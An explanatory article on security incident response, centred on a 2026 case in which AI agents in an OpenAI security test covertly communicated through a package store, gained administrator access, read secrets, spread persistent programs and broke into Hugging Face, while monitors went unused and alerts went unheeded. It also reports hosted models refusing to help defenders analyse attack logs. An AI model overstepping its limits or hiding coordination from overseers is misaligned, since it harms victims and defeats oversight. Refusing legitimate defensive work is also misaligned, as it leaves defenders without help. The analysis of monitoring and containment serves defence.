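If each alert takes five minutes to check, alerting on the first signal alone creates about 91 hours of work a day. Requiring both signals reduces that to less than eight hours, but the company then misses 19 malicious events a day instead of 10. The extra misses matter little if all 100 malicious events belong to one intrusion and the company catches an early one, but they matter more if the events are separate intrusions.

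Independent signals are hard to find because one harmless cause often triggers several. When an administrator replaces a server, they may create an account, read stored credentials and open new connections within an hour. If 10% rather than 1% of the first detector's false alerts also trigger the second signal, the company gets about 100 false alerts a day, and the share of alerts that are real falls from 89% to 45%.

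Requiring two signals before alerting lets an intruder prevent the alert by avoiding either one. Taking the signals from different systems, such as the login system and the firewall, helps because an intruder who controls one machine can't suppress both. An alert on a decoy credential doesn't need a second signal, because harmless activity rarely triggers it.

### What OpenAI saw, and what it did

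OpenAI's history shows that a real alert isn't enough by itself. The table gives the three main alerts, with times in UTC.

| Alert in 2026 | What responders saw | What they decided | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a security test scanning the network and using the package store for messages and as a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | Agents kept the administrator access they had gained the day before, and were running their own programs in the store by 29 June |
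| 5 July | Signs of an administrator-level takeover of the store, after an outage | Responders took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt it | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Unusual requests involving the store's identities | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 | In between, agents read the 956 secrets and took control of a host machine |

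On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly traced the activity to a test. However, knowing the source of an alert doesn't show that the activity is safe. Some scanning may be expected in a hacking test, but OpenAI had not intended the improvised message board.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also notes. At least two groups within the company had seen the board by 5 July, but the leaders responsible for the response that day did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI therefore restarted the tests without understanding how the agents had been working together.

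On 19 July, the first recorded stop came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the first alert. The agents took control of the host machine nearly four hours after the alert and created another administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours later.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes missed warnings. That describes May and June well, but detection failed too. OpenAI's timeline shows no alert between 5 and 19 July, which includes the whole break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors that examined models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests.

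OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if the staff who received it had stopped the test.

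### Deciding in advance when to stop

In August, OpenAI set targets for responding to its chain-of-thought monitors. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity becoming apparent. The most severe alerts go to on-duty staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a system to stop tests when nobody answers, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

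Together, the two limits allow about an hour. An hour after the alert on 19 July would have been 13:03, well before the secrets were recorded as being read at 14:43. But an hour is a long time for agents as fast as those at Hugging Face. The limits are also only targets, and OpenAI's August documents don't show how often the company meets them.

Under the new pause rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June the test continued because they saw no need to stop it. The rule could still fail if staff assumed an alarm was false because it came from the security test. OpenAI is therefore writing a list of behaviour that requires escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised communication between agents, both of which occurred in June.

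Automatic shutdown would be faster, but it would make false alerts more disruptive. If the invented company stopped a program after every alert from the first detector, it would interrupt legitimate work about 1,000 times a day. It could instead shut programs down automatically only when someone uses a decoy credential or when two good signals both indicate escalation, and send weaker alerts to a person.

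### Containment, step by step

Responders should usually stop the workload first, because a running agent can undo their other repairs. This can be difficult. According to noze, the agents at Hugging Face had self-restarting programs on 11 nodes, so ending one would not have been enough. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

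The next step is to isolate the affected machines from the network. Responders generally shouldn't erase the machines yet, because they may hold evidence of what the intruder took. When OpenAI took its package store offline, it preserved the store's files. Hugging Face's timeline ends shortly after its security team cut off network access.

Responders then revoke every credential the intruder could have read, even if they have no evidence that anyone used it. If they did this while the intruder still controlled a program with access to the vault, the intruder could collect the replacements. But if an intruder has copied a powerful credential to a machine the company doesn't control, responders should revoke it immediately. They also need to know which legitimate programs use it, because revoking it could stop the invented company's nightly backups.

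After that, the organisation rebuilds compromised machines from copies it knows are clean. Repairing a machine in place is quicker but relies on finding every change the intruder made. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster and its database. Hugging Face also rebuilt its compromised nodes and closed the flaws that had let the agents in, because the rebuilt machines would otherwise have been just as vulnerable.

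Finally, responders look for remaining access by checking for unfamiliar accounts, credentials, scheduled jobs and connections, and by confirming that the old credentials no longer work. On 20 July, OpenAI removed six containers that models had created and disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages. Hugging Face compared its published packages and container images with their expected digital fingerprints. This check can reveal altered software even if nobody knows how an intruder might have altered it.

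### Hugging Face's AI-assisted investigation

Hugging Face says AI helped it find the intrusion. Its system uses a language model to sort security alerts and separate real signals from daily noise, and a combination of these signals revealed the compromise. But according to noze's description of the company's later timeline, several security tools had produced signals whose severity nobody had properly raised, and the signals were not combined into a full picture while the attack was under way.

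Both accounts can be true if the AI system connected the signals too late to prevent most of the damage. The break-in started early on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

AI was more clearly useful for investigating the attack afterwards. Hugging Face had language-model agents read the full log, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

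Much of the evidence was encoded, so a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the exposed secrets, according to noze. Investigators found the rest after they reproduced the agents' encoding. Without that step, they could have revoked only the readable credentials and left many others working.

An analysis agent is also exposed to prompt injection, because it has to read text that an intruder wrote. It should therefore work on a copy of the logs and have no permission to change accounts. A person should check its most important conclusions against the original log entries.

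### The dispute over refusals

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading models that other companies host. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The requests contained real attack commands and harmful code, so the models' safeguards blocked them, unable to distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

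A provider has reason to refuse because it often can't verify who is asking. A criminal can claim to be investigating an attack, and an explanation of how harmful code works may help someone use it again. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Critics reply that refusals can hurt defenders most when they are short of time. Nvidia, whose chips run many AI models, made this argument when it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants defenders to have powerful open tools they can control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but rejected the claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants rigorous testing before release to determine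 whether a particular open model increases the risk. Both companies have a commercial interest in their position.

In this incident, the refusals hindered the victim without stopping the intruder, whose models ran with reduced safeguards inside OpenAI. But one case can't show how many attacks refusals prevent elsewhere. By Hugging Face's account, the refusals interfered with the log analysis, but other AI tools had already helped raise the alarm, so Help Net Security overstates the problem when it says effective defence would have been impossible without switching models.

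Providers can reduce the conflict by checking customers' identities in advance and giving approved defenders fewer restrictions. Hugging Face has joined OpenAI's programme for this, Trusted Access. Approved defenders still have to send sensitive logs to another company, and an organisation that applies during an attack may have to wait. A small company that can't run a capable model itself could ask an outside incident-response firm which model it uses and whether the firm has tested it on real attack logs.
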